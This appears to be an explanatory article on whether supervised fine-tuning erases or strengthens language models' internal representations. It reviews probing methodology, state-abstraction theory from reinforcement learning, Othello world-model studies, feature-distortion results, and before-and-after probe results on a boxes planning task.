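# Does supervised fine-tuning wash out what pre-trained language models prefer to represent? The evidence, and how to test base models directly

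## Pre-trained models, fine-tuning and probes: the background to the question

A large language model usually goes through two stages of training. In pre-training, a developer trains a neural network on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In fine-tuning, the developer or someone else trains the network further on a much smaller set of examples so that it does a particular job or behaves in a particular way. Fine-tuning plainly changes what the model writes, but it is much less clear how it affects the information about a situation that the model builds up internally as it processes a text.

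In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (2024), Li, Cao and Cheung gave language models a description of a row of containers, the objects in each, and a desired arrangement, and had them write the moves to reach it. After fine-tuning, the models solved most of these puzzles. Just before a model wrote its next action, its internal state encoded which object to handle next and which direction to go, but almost nothing about which container held which object. Fine-tuning may have removed the information about locations. Or that information may never have reached that point in the computation, since the locations were about as hard to find there before fine-tuning.

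### What the two stages of training do

During pre-training, a network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that define it, to raise the probability of the token that came next. A base model has had only this training, and it continues text. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* gives the same prompt, from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do, to the base version of Ministral-3-8B and to the instruct version, which its developer has fine-tuned to follow instructions or chat. The base version continues the prompt as a passage of text, while the instruct version responds to it as a request for advice.

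Researchers often use "base model" more loosely, for whatever model a fine-tuning run starts from. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applies the term to an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 1B. Li and colleagues describe their Llama, Mistral and Phi models as pre-trained, but these are also chat or instruct releases. If the starting point is an instruct model, a before-and-after comparison cannot show what pre-training alone produced, because the "before" model has already been fine-tuned.

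The commonest kind of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on pairs of an input x and an example output y. It minimises this loss:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) for the probability that the model gives to the i-th example output after the i-th input. An example output with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the loss; one with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1. Training therefore raises the probability of the example outputs. The loss depends on the network's internal representations only through these probabilities. A representation that helps produce the example outputs tends to grow stronger as a by-product. If a representation doesn't help, the loss neither protects it nor directly favors removing it.

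SFT can adjust every weight, or, to save computing resources, it can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a correction to some of the network's weight matrices. The model then uses W + (α/r)BA in place of a matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices, r (the rank) is the narrow dimension they share, and α is a fixed scaling factor. With a rank of 32, correcting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Li and colleagues used rank 32, and trained on only 10,000 of their 50,000 examples to avoid altering the models' representations too much. The correction can still be large, though, because a low rank limits only its form.

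A model can also attempt a new task without fine-tuning. In-context learning (ICL) uses a prompt with a few worked examples (two in the box experiment) and leaves the weights unchanged. Researchers can therefore use ICL to study the model on the same task before fine-tuning. However, an untuned model may fail the task even with examples. If it does, information may be missing from its representations only because the model isn't doing the task.

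### Hidden states and the point of decision

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, called the hidden state, for each token. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives the length of this vector for several models, including 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer adds its output to a running sum and passes the sum on.

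A token's hidden state can reflect only that token and the ones before it. The network computes the probabilities of the next token from the hidden state of the last one. A mechanism called attention lets each token draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens, so the location of a key can stay at the word "key" until a later step needs it. Li and colleagues found that object locations were easy to read at the tokens naming the objects, even in a fine-tuned model whose hidden state at the last token hardly contained them.

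### Four things fine-tuning could do to a representation

Suppose a base model represents some fact about the boxes. Fine-tuning on a narrow task could affect this representation in four ways, and whether anyone can recover the fact depends on which one occurs.

*Erasure* means that the weights change so much that the network no longer computes the fact at any token or layer. Sun and Dredze (2025), in *Amuro & Char*, studied two models on 18 datasets and concluded that a fine-tuned model may forget domain knowledge and tasks that were missing from its tuning data. Erasure would make a model's answers worse in this way, but other causes could too, and a test score alone can't distinguish them.

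*Failure to carry forward* is less drastic than erasure. The network still computes the fact where the text mentions it, but no longer carries it to the last token, where it computes the decision. Anyone who examines only the last token will find the fact missing and may mistake this for erasure.

In an *overlay*, the pre-trained mechanism survives mostly intact, and fine-tuning adds a thin new mechanism on top that changes the output. Removing or bypassing the new mechanism should bring back the old behaviour. Tsatsos attributes a finding of this kind to Jain and colleagues, who worked with simple synthetic tasks. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the name Surface Alignment Hypothesis for the related, broader view that SFT mainly draws out abilities the model already has. Supporters of this view point out that about a thousand examples can be enough.

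*Strengthening* means that the same components do the same job more strongly after fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues, again in Tsatsos's summary, found this when they traced how a model keeps track of which entity has which attribute. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports a result consistent with this. In the open model OLMo-2-7B, a classifier's accuracy at reading such a pairing from the hidden state rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT.

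One training run may well do several of these at once, to different facts. A crude measure of change can't distinguish them, because a hidden state can look almost unchanged overall while the part that matters has moved. Chopra compared hidden states before and after SFT by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and found values of 0.96 or more on every task. Chopra then split the same hidden states into finer features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector as a sum of a few interpretable directions. On one task, the similarity of those features fell to 0.557 in a late layer.

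### How a probe works and what its score means

Researchers usually look for a particular fact in a hidden state with a probe, which is a small classifier. They run many texts through the model with its weights frozen, record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and label each hidden state with the true answer, such as which container holds the key. They train the probe on some of these labeled states and test it on the rest. For each possible answer, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden-state vector, and it picks the answer with the highest sum. More powerful probes add one or more layers between the vector and the output.

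*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8. We can't tell whether that is high or low without a comparison, such as a guesser that always picks the most common answer, or a probe on a network with random weights. The choice of comparison can change whether a score looks good. Ravulapalli and Chadha's task has 25 possible answers, so random guessing is right 4% of the time. But in one of their set-ups, a prompt mentions only six of the 25, and guessing among those six is right 17% of the time.

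Li and colleagues put their scores on a common scale, which they call the recovery rate:

recovery rate = max(x − β, 0) / (1 − β) × 100

The probe's score is x, and β is the score of a random baseline that guesses each answer in proportion to its frequency. If a probe scores 0.80 and the baseline scores 0.20, the probe has improved on the baseline by 0.60 out of a possible 0.80, so the recovery rate is 75. With a baseline of 0.50, the same probe score gives a recovery rate of 60. A score at or below the baseline gives a recovery rate of 0.

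This corrects for how easy each fact is to guess, but some facts are still harder to score on than others. Li and colleagues count an answer about a container's contents as right only if the probe gets the whole set of objects right, while the agent's position is a single label. A low rate may mean that the fact is absent, that it is at another token or layer, or that it is in a form the probe is too simple to read.

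### When the probe does the work itself

High scores carry the opposite risk, because the hidden state may preserve the input text so completely that a strong enough probe can work out the answer on its own. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) gives an example from a task similar to the boxes one. People in a story carry objects from room to room, and the decoder has to name each object's location after every sentence. An elaborate decoder, which first worked out where each person was and who held what and then applied a fixed rule, reached 98.1% from the model's hidden states. The same kind of decoder reached 98.5% when given only the current sentence's input embeddings, the word vectors before the model has processed them, so the decoder itself was tracking the objects. A plain linear probe trained directly on object locations reached 42.0%.

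*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a check for this. The real task was to label each word with its part of speech. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 on parts of speech and 92.8 on the random labels, a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe scored almost the same on parts of speech (97.2) but only 71.2 on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0.

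*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible solver of a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task a poor likeness of real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the representations came from a randomised model, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Control tasks also suit facts about single words better than facts about situations, though they can be adapted. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, shuffles the true labels among hidden states at the same position in the text, so that a probe gains nothing from position alone. Control tasks remain standard, and a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents them as a baseline for probe scores.

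Li and colleagues used two-layer probes without a random-label control, but noted that these probes often failed. When a fairly strong probe can't find a fact, that is better evidence of the fact's absence than a weak probe's failure would be. The failures do less to show that the successful probes read facts from the model, because some facts may be easier than others for a probe to learn on its own.

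### What the text already gives away

Even a well-built probe may detect only what the words of the prompt already reveal. The simplest check is to train a second classifier on the text alone. Tsatsos did this for probes that separate harmful requests from safe ones. The comparison uses AUC, the probability that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random safe one (0.5 is chance). On a test set with alarming words in both classes, the best text-only classifier reached 0.728 and the probes 0.878 to 0.931. On prompts from another source, the text classifier reached 0.640 and the weakest probe 0.669, so that probe lost nearly all of its advantage. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a steeper fall in one probe's score, from 99.6% on data like its training set to 29.5% on one collection of harmful prompts it had not seen.

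The danger is obvious for the boxes, since the prompt states where everything starts. Ravulapalli and Chadha probed models on a similar task in which objects change boxes. Their probes recovered an object's initial location with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but its current location with an accuracy of 0.00 to 0.29. If they had tested only on objects that stayed put, they might have concluded that the models kept track of where objects were.

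Subtracting a baseline score from a probe score has a flaw of its own, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, set out to repair. Imagine a hidden state that encodes a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe on this hidden state would do worse than a probe on the bare word, and the subtraction would come out negative, although the hidden state holds exactly what the word lacks. Conditional probing gives the baseline B to both probes and measures what the hidden state h adds:

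Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Conditional probing compares two probes. The first sees the baseline and the hidden state together, and the second sees the baseline with zeros in place of the hidden state. This comparison can change conclusions about where a model holds information. In the language model RoBERTa, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word itself faded, while the rest lasted into deeper layers.

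### Whether the model uses the fact

A probe could pass all of these checks even if the fact it detects plays no part in the model's output, because the probe may rely on a direction in the hidden state that the model doesn't use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials where a model had answered incorrectly.

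Information about the correct answer can reach a model's output scores without changing its answer, as Ravulapalli and Chadha show with a toy example. Suppose the correct answer is either A or B. The model always scores A at 0, and it scores B at −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. It always answers A because A's score is higher, yet B's score is enough to tell which answer is correct. The model's wrong answers therefore don't show that the information was lost on its way to the output.

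To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers change the hidden state and watch the output. One approach removes a property. Belinkov describes work by Elazar and colleagues, who repeatedly trained a linear probe and deleted the direction it relied on. Removing a property that probes read well did not always affect the model's predictions much. The other approach pushes the hidden state towards a chosen answer. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open base model, Ravulapalli and Chadha steered towards the answer their probe had read and corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random push of the same size. The direction can therefore change the output, but they acknowledge that this leaves open whether the model relies on it without intervention.

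A failed intervention is even weaker evidence. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) steered a model towards a different answer at the point where it was about to respond, and none of the 400 answers changed. Steering at that point should work if the method works at all, so the paper treated the result as uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about whether the model uses the decoded information.

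### What "preference" means here

Any finite set of examples fits many different rules, and a model's preference, or inductive bias, is its tendency to learn one kind of rule over another. The term doesn't imply wishes or experience. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured this preference in *Learning Which Features Matter* by fine-tuning models on sentences that two rules classified the same way, for instance one about the form of the main verb and one about the order of "the" and "a". They then tested the models on sentences where the rules disagreed. Models with little pre-training relied on the superficial feature even though they could represent the grammatical one, so a model can represent a feature without preferring it.

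A base model's innate preference here means what it favours before any fine-tuning, mainly which facts its hidden states carry and, in experiments on behaviour, which answers it favours. "Innate" is relative to fine-tuning, since the preference may come from the pre-training text. For the boxes, this gives a prediction that a measurement could refute. Before any fine-tuning, a probe at the last token should recover the next object to grab more readily than the contents of a distant crate, even after accounting for what the probe can compute by itself and what can be inferred from the prompt alone.

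## What theory says a goal-oriented representation is, and why fine-tuning could favour it

Which object to grab next and what a distant crate contains are both facts about the boxes, but only the first determines what the agent should do now. Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act from rewards, makes this distinction precise. Whether fine-tuning would strengthen a network's representation of one kind of fact and damage its representation of the other is a separate question that depends on how training changes the network's weights.

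### States, actions, transitions and rewards

A decision problem in reinforcement learning has four parts. A state s is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and an action a is something the agent can do in it. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward R(s, a) is the numerical score for taking action a in state s.

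In Li and colleagues' boxes task, the state includes both the current arrangement and the desired one, because the reward depends on both. Nothing happens by chance, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. The reward is positive for the action that completes the arrangement, negative for any other legal action, and lower still for an illegal one, such as grabbing an object from a container the agent isn't next to.

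A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The optimal policy, π*, collects the most total reward. The value Q*(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts optimally from then on:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q*.

### Three levels of abstraction

A state abstraction is a function φ that replaces each state s with a shorter description, φ(s). It merges two states if it gives them the same description, because the description alone can't distinguish them. Abstractions differ in which states they can merge. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts existing proposals into five kinds according to what each preserves. The study of the boxes task uses three of them.

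A *world-preserving* abstraction may merge two states s₁ and s₂ only if, for every action a and every abstract state x,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ_{s′: φ(s′)=x} T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ_{s′: φ(s′)=x} T(s′ | s₂, a)

Each sum is the probability of landing somewhere in the group of states that share the description x. Under this condition, the description is enough to predict the next description and reward, and so on into the future. Li and colleagues call this level "world-irrelevant", meaning that the abstraction drops only what is irrelevant to the world's dynamics.

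The goal-oriented levels of abstraction are the *Q\*-preserving* and *π\*-preserving* ones. A Q\*-preserving abstraction may merge two states only if Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a. It keeps the long-run value of everything the agent could do now, but it need not keep enough to predict what the world will look like afterwards. A π\*-preserving abstraction may merge two states whenever π*(s₁) = π*(s₂), so it keeps only the best action.

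The levels are nested because rewards and transitions determine Q*, which in turn determines the best action. A world-preserving description therefore contains all the goal-related facts, at least implicitly. Finding the next object to grab with a probe is consistent with all three levels. To show that a model has a goal-oriented abstraction, researchers also have to show that facts about the rest of the world are missing from the representation.

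### Three boxes, a key and a coin

Suppose three boxes stand in a row and the agent is at the left one. The agent must move a key from the right box to the left box and leave a coin where it is. Each legal action carries a penalty of 1. An illegal action carries a penalty of 3 and changes nothing. The puzzle ends when everything is in place.

The best plan takes six actions: move right twice, grab the key, move left twice and put the key down. So "move right" has a value of −6. An illegal action subtracts 3 and leaves the same six actions to do, so its value is −9.

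Renaming the boxes changes only the raw state. The agent moves left or right and handles whatever is beside it, so the names never affect a transition or a reward. (They would if the agent had to give commands such as "go to Crate A".)

Moving the coin and its required place from the middle box to the right box changes the world. After one step to the right, "grab coin" would be legal in the first version and illegal in the second, so a world-preserving description has to distinguish them. But no action available at the left box changes in value. If the coin is instead in the agent's own box, "grab coin" is legal immediately, and its value rises from −9 to −8. It still wastes two actions, one to pick the coin up and one to put it back, so the best action is still to move right.

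| Action at the left box | Coin in middle box | Coin in right box | Coin in left box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Grab coin | −9 | −9 | −8 |
| Anything else (illegal) | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A Q*-preserving description can merge the first two columns but not the third. A π*-preserving description can merge all three.

The boundary between levels depends partly on the reward scheme. If the penalty for an illegal action were 2, "grab coin" would have a value of −8 whether it was legal or not, and the Q*-preserving level could ignore the coin. The size of the penalties usually doesn't affect the abstract states. Li and colleagues leave it unspecified on the grounds that it never does, but this tie is an exception. The boundary also depends on the task. The coin's colour is irrelevant here, but it would matter if the agent had to paint the coin red.

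The facts that Li and colleagues probe for follow the same pattern:

- Container names belong to the raw state only.
- The world-preserving level needs the contents of every container, the agent's location and what the agent holds, along with the desired arrangement.
- The Q*-preserving level needs the agent's location, what it holds, what is in the container beside it, which containers it still has to visit, and the next object.
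- The π*-preserving level needs only the next object and its direction.

The agent's location appears at two of the abstract levels, so finding it doesn't show which of the two is present. The contents of distant containers are a better test, because only the world-preserving level needs them.

These definitions require exact equality, which will be rare among hidden states made of thousands of continuous numbers. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that exact abstractions help little when no two situations are exactly alike, so they study approximate ones. Probing results are also a matter of degree. A model may carry most of the information about one fact and a little about another, and so fit none of the three levels exactly.

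### When the best action is enough

According to Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, an agent that plans from a world-preserving or Q*-preserving description will find a plan that is optimal in the original problem, but an agent that plans from a π*-preserving description may not. The same holds for Q-learning, in which the agent estimates action values from experience. If it sees only a π*-preserving description, it can settle on values that recommend the wrong action.

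Their example is a small grid with four variables: the agent's horizontal position, its vertical position, a colour and a counter. Raising the counter always carries a penalty of 1, while the penalty for raising the colour grows with its current value. The Q*-preserving level must keep the colour and both coordinates. The best action depends on the horizontal position alone, but an agent that plans using only that variable gets a poor policy.

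For example, "move right" is the best action at both the left box and the middle box, so a π*-preserving description can merge the two. The merged description omits whether the key is one step away or two, so a planner that uses it can't reliably estimate each action's value.

A model that learns by imitation doesn't face this problem, because its training examples already contain the right action for each state, and it can copy that action without working out any values. SFT on optimal plans is imitation, so in principle the coarsest level is enough for it. Jong and Stone call this level's criterion for ignoring a feature "policy irrelevance". They contrast it with an older criterion, which let an agent ignore a feature only if states that were otherwise identical shared the same one-step model. Applying the older criterion required knowing the true model of the environment.

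### Why Othello can't settle the matter easily

A probe can reveal which level a model has learned only if the levels differ in content. Li and colleagues make this a condition for a fair test and argue that a well-known experiment fails it. In that experiment, researchers trained a small GPT model on transcripts of the board game Othello, then read the state of the board from the model's hidden states. The set of legal moves in Othello reveals most of the board, so a model that had learned only what it needed to choose legal moves would also carry most of the board. Many people took the probe's success as evidence that the model had built a model of the world, but the probe would succeed either way.

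Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the stronger reading. They trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, Mistral and Llama 2. The models reached up to 99% accuracy on what the paper calls unsupervised grounding and learned very similar board features, so the original result is unlikely to have been a quirk of one network. The ambiguity remains, though, because all seven learned to predict moves and could have converged on whatever features predict moves.

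Different Othello boards can have the same legal moves, which makes a better test possible. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models that had learned to predict Othello moves to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those of the true board, so the models had recovered enough of the board to work out the moves.

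In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested how the models generalise. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a small set of labelled games, and recorded the labels it gave to other games, repeating this with many random labellings. A model that generalised by board would give the same label to two games that had reached the same board, and would not consistently give matching labels to games with different boards. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as a transformer that started from random weights (0.708). It scored 0.624 for telling different boards apart, while the one that started from random weights scored 0.843. Learning to predict moves had made the transformer more likely to treat different boards alike. All five architectures in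 the study were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves.

This favours the goal-oriented reading of Othello, although it measures what a model learns easily rather than what its hidden states contain. It also shows that average accuracy over all 64 squares is the wrong measure. The informative cases are pairs of different boards that allow the same moves. In the boxes task, the equivalent is a coin that moves between two distant boxes.

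### What the fine-tuning loss rewards

If every training example shows the single best action π*(s) for state s, a model can reach the lowest possible loss even if its hidden state at the point of decision encodes only π*(s). The SFT loss therefore favours encoding facts about the best action, but it does not directly penalise keeping other facts about the state.

The same loss can explain why Li and colleagues found object locations at earlier tokens but hardly at the last one. The plan will require those locations at some point, so the loss favours keeping them where later steps can retrieve them, but not copying them to every step. A fine-tuned model could therefore have a goal-oriented abstraction at the last token and still represent most of the world state at other tokens in the prompt.

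The same reasoning applies to pre-training. If a prompt makes a plan the likely continuation, carrying facts about the next action to the last token helps even a base model predict what comes next. So we can't tell from the loss alone which stage of training a goal-oriented leaning comes from. Pre-training data is more varied, though. Internet text that describes some boxes may continue with a question about any of them, whereas the fine-tuning examples always continue with a plan.

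If fine-tuning does destroy facts that the task doesn't use, it must do so mainly through interference. The same weights help to compute many different facts, and an update that improves the prediction of actions can disturb the others as a side effect. (Weight decay, a common addition that steadily shrinks the weights, can also erode unused features. In LoRA, however, it shrinks the correction and so pulls the model back towards its pre-trained weights.)

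### How fine-tuning can distort pre-trained features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, worked out one form of interference in a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It has two layers and no non-linear steps:

f(x) = vᵀBx

The matrix B turns an input x with d numbers into k features, where k is much smaller than d (the paper suggests k = 100 and d = 10,000). The vector v, called the head, combines the features into a single output. Pre-training has produced a good B, but the head is new, so it starts at zero or random values. Full fine-tuning then adjusts both v and B. The alternative, linear probing, freezes B and trains only v.

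With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the correct outputs in Y, the squared error has this gradient with respect to B:

∇_B L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

If a direction u is at right angles to all the training inputs, then Xu = 0, so the gradient does not change Bu, and the features in that direction stay the same. Features in the directions that the training inputs cover change along with the head. The head ends up matched to these changed features, but it is also applied to the unchanged ones.

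For example, suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, pre-training has found exactly that feature, and all the training inputs lie along x₁. If we freeze the feature and train only the head, the head goes from 0 to 1 and the network is right everywhere. If we train the feature and head together in very small steps, the difference between the square of the head and the square of the weight on x₁ stays constant. The head stops at about 0.786 and the weight on x₁ at about 1.272. Their product is 1, so the network gets every training example right. But the weight on x₂ is still 1, so an input of (0, 1) gives about 0.786 instead of 1.

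The general theorem gives a lower bound on the error for inputs unlike the training data:

√L_ood ≥ √σ · [ (c/√k) · min(a, a²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here σ measures how well the new inputs cover every direction, and c measures how far the pre-trained features extend into directions that the training inputs lack. The vector w* holds the true weights from input to output, a is the mismatch between the starting head and the ideal head, and ε is the error in the pre-trained features. The theorem assumes that the training data leave many directions uncovered, that the new inputs include some of those directions, and that training takes infinitesimally small steps. The bound holds at every moment of training, so stopping early doesn't avoid the problem. If ε is large, the right-hand side is negative and the bound gives no information.

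The result depends heavily on *a*, the head's starting value. Kumar and colleagues prove that full fine-tuning adds no error on new inputs if the pre-trained features are perfect and the head has first been trained alone. The numerical case shows why, since a head that starts at 1 already gives the right answers and leaves no error to drive any change.

Experiments with image classifiers matched the predictions. On images like the training data, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and training the head alone averaged 82.9%. Across ten sets of unfamiliar images, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and training the head alone averaged 66.2%. Training the head first and then the whole network gave 85.7% on images like the training data and 68.9% on unfamiliar ones. With a weaker pre-trained model, full fine-tuning did better than training the head alone on unfamiliar images too, as the theory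 allows.

The paper also measured how far the features moved on a dataset of animal photographs. They moved by 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones, which is the predicted direction, but the unfamiliar images' features still moved 89% as far. The unfamiliar images showed other species of the same animals, so they overlapped with the training data, and the theory doesn't require their features to stay still. Even so, in a deep network the disturbance can spread well beyond the training examples.

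This kind of distortion can make a model worse at something without erasing any information from its hidden states. In the numerical case, the feature responds to x₂ exactly as it did before fine-tuning, and a newly trained probe could read that response perfectly. Fine-tuning has removed only the earlier match between the features and the head.

### From linear networks to language models

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the argument to transformers. They used the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats the network's output as a linear function of small changes to its weights. The change in the feature vector h for an input x is then

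h_after(x) − h_before(x) ≈ η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, V₀ is the head at the start of fine-tuning, and δᵢ is the gap between the correct answer and the model's predicted probabilities on the i-th training example. The kernel K(x, xᵢ) measures how much an update that changes the features of xᵢ also changes those of x. In the linear network, K is zero for inputs at right angles to all the training data, which recovers Kumar and colleagues' result. Any two boxes puzzles share most of their wording, so K between them is unlikely to be near zero.

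The formula also shows that the features don't have to move as far when the head is larger, because a small change in them then produces a big change in the output. Training the head alone makes it much larger. In tests on RoBERTa, its size rose from 0.78 to 31 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. LoRA fine-tuning on that task then moved the features by 4.6, compared with 10.6 when the head had no prior training.

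LoRA does not guarantee that fine-tuning will preserve pre-trained features. For the linear network, Tomihari and Sato prove that the part of LoRA's kernel that involves feature changes is, with high probability, close to a rescaled copy of the same part under full fine-tuning. The scale depends on the rank and initialization of the LoRA matrices. They acknowledge that the kernel approximation may not capture real training dynamics and that their theory covers only a single pass of training. Their experiments cover only classification.

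That last limit matters most here, because SFT doesn't need a new head the way a classifier does. It normally starts with the output matrix from pre-training, which already fits the model's features. This makes the main cause of distortion in Kumar and colleagues' analysis much weaker, so we should expect SFT to distort the features less than their theorem suggests. But a well-matched head protects the features only if they already contain what the task needs. If a base model doesn't yet compute which object to handle next, no head can extract that from its features, and fine-tuning has to change them to reduce the loss.

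The theory also compares familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, whereas the boxes question compares two facts about the same input, so it doesn't directly predict that fine-tuning will preserve the representation of the next object but not that of the distant crate. The term V₀ᵀδᵢ does hint at which facts should change. On a narrow task, the errors mostly involve the few tokens the task uses, such as object names and directions, so fine-tuning pushes the final features mostly along the directions that make those tokens more or less likely. Facts about the next action should change the most. Facts about distant boxes would change only where they share those directions, or share weights in earlier layers with the facts the task needs.

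## Probing models before and after fine-tuning on planning tasks

If the argument from the loss is right, fine-tuning a model to write plans should make facts about the next action much easier to recover at the last token, but facts about distant boxes only slightly easier or harder to recover there. Li and colleagues published recovery rates for ten facts in five models, before and after SFT, so we can check this prediction for each fact.

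### The boxes task

The task is called REPLACE. Each prompt explains the rules, names the containers from left to right, and gives the agent's position, the contents of each container and the desired contents. The model has to write the actions that turn the current arrangement into the desired one. The agent can move one step left or right, grab an object from the container beside it, or put an object into that container. It can hold several objects at once. If the desired arrangement leaves an object out, the agent should be holding that object at the end.

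One of the paper's examples has five containers:

| Container | Contents at the start | Desired contents |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket A | car, key | car |
| Basket A | creature, letter | creature |
| Basket B | beer | nothing |
| Crate A | coat | beer, coat |
| Basket C | crown | crown |

The agent started at Basket B and has moved one step left, so it is now beside Basket A. The next object is the letter, and its direction is "in the nearby container" (the other possible answers are left, right and "with the agent"). The containers the agent still has to visit are at positions 0, −1, +1 and +2 relative to where it stands. It grabs the letter here and the key one step to the left, then carries the beer from Basket B to Crate A. The crown is irrelevant to the plan, but a full description of the world has to include it.

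Li and colleagues generated two datasets, GRIPPER and COOK, each with 50,000 puzzles for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing. GRIPPER uses rows of containers like the one above, and its puzzles take two to six actions. It has equal shares of four kinds of prompt. The first is plain, and the second uses rare nouns and gives objects colours and sizes. The third doesn't state what the agent should end up holding, so the model has to infer it. The fourth also lists actions the agent has already taken, and the model has to use them to work out the current arrangement. COOK replaces the row with six rooms in a two-by-three grid and the objects with food ingredients. The agent moves north, south, east or west, and the wording comes from TextWorld, a generator of text-based games.

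### How well the models planned

The before-and-after comparison covers Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-medium, the largest Phi-3 model in the study. Before fine-tuning, the models used in-context learning (ICL), with two solved puzzles in the prompt. Fine-tuning consisted of one pass through 10,000 training puzzles in batches of eight, or 1,250 updates to the LoRA weights.

That was enough to change their behaviour substantially. Llama 2 13B's success rate rose from 3.07% to 88.30% on GRIPPER, where 84.02% of its answers reached the goal in the fewest possible actions, and from 1.70% to 85.11% on COOK. The other Llama and Mistral models also started low. The best of them, Llama 3 8B, solved 10.36% of the GRIPPER puzzles before SFT, while Phi-3-medium solved 18.78%.

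Even before SFT, 62.41% of Llama 2 13B's predictions on GRIPPER obeyed the rules, but the legal moves it wrote often didn't help solve the task.

### Where the probes looked

The probes read the hidden state six layers from the end of the model, at the last token before it writes its next action. Li and colleagues chose this layer over the last layer and the one twelve from the end because it worked best on validation puzzles. Single-layer probes did almost as well as the two-layer ones. With Llama 2 13B, using a single layer changed only two scores by a point or more, lowering the one for the nearby container's contents to 80.9 and the one for the containers still to visit to 55. Adding a third layer to the probes improved nothing, so one more step of computation would probably not have been enough to recover the facts they missed.

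For some questions, the probe needs to know which object is being asked about, as well as the model's hidden state. To decide whether the third container holds the crown, for example, it gets a second vector that represents the crown. This vector can be the plain embedding of the word or the average of the model's hidden states at the tokens that mention the object. For each fact, Li and colleagues chose the vector for which adding the last token's hidden state helped the probe most.

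For object locations, the baseline was the plain word embedding, so the location score measures how much the last token adds to that embedding, not whether the model represents the location anywhere.

### What changed after fine-tuning

These are the recovery rates for Llama 2 13B on GRIPPER:

| Fact | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next object | 17.5 | 91.7 |
| Next object | 11.6 | 79.6 |
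| Containers still to visit | 0.0 | 58.7 |
| Contents of the nearby container | 44.0 | 90.9 |
| Agent's location | 16.8 | 97.5 |
| What the agent holds now | 32.0 | 29.2 |
| Current contents of each container | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| Desired contents of each container | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| What the agent should hold at the end | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Container names | 21.1 | 18.0 |

After fine-tuning, probe scores rose by 47 to 81 points for five facts, all of which help determine the next action or its value. Scores hardly changed for facts needed only for a world-preserving description. Li and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly enhances goal-oriented abstractions.

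The row for what the agent currently holds is an exception. Its score stayed near 30, even though this fact also affects the value of the agent's actions, since the agent can't put down an object it isn't holding. The fine-tuned model solves most puzzles, so it presumably retrieves this information when needed, perhaps by attending to the tokens that describe earlier actions. Facts relevant to the task were more likely to reach the last token, but not all of them did.

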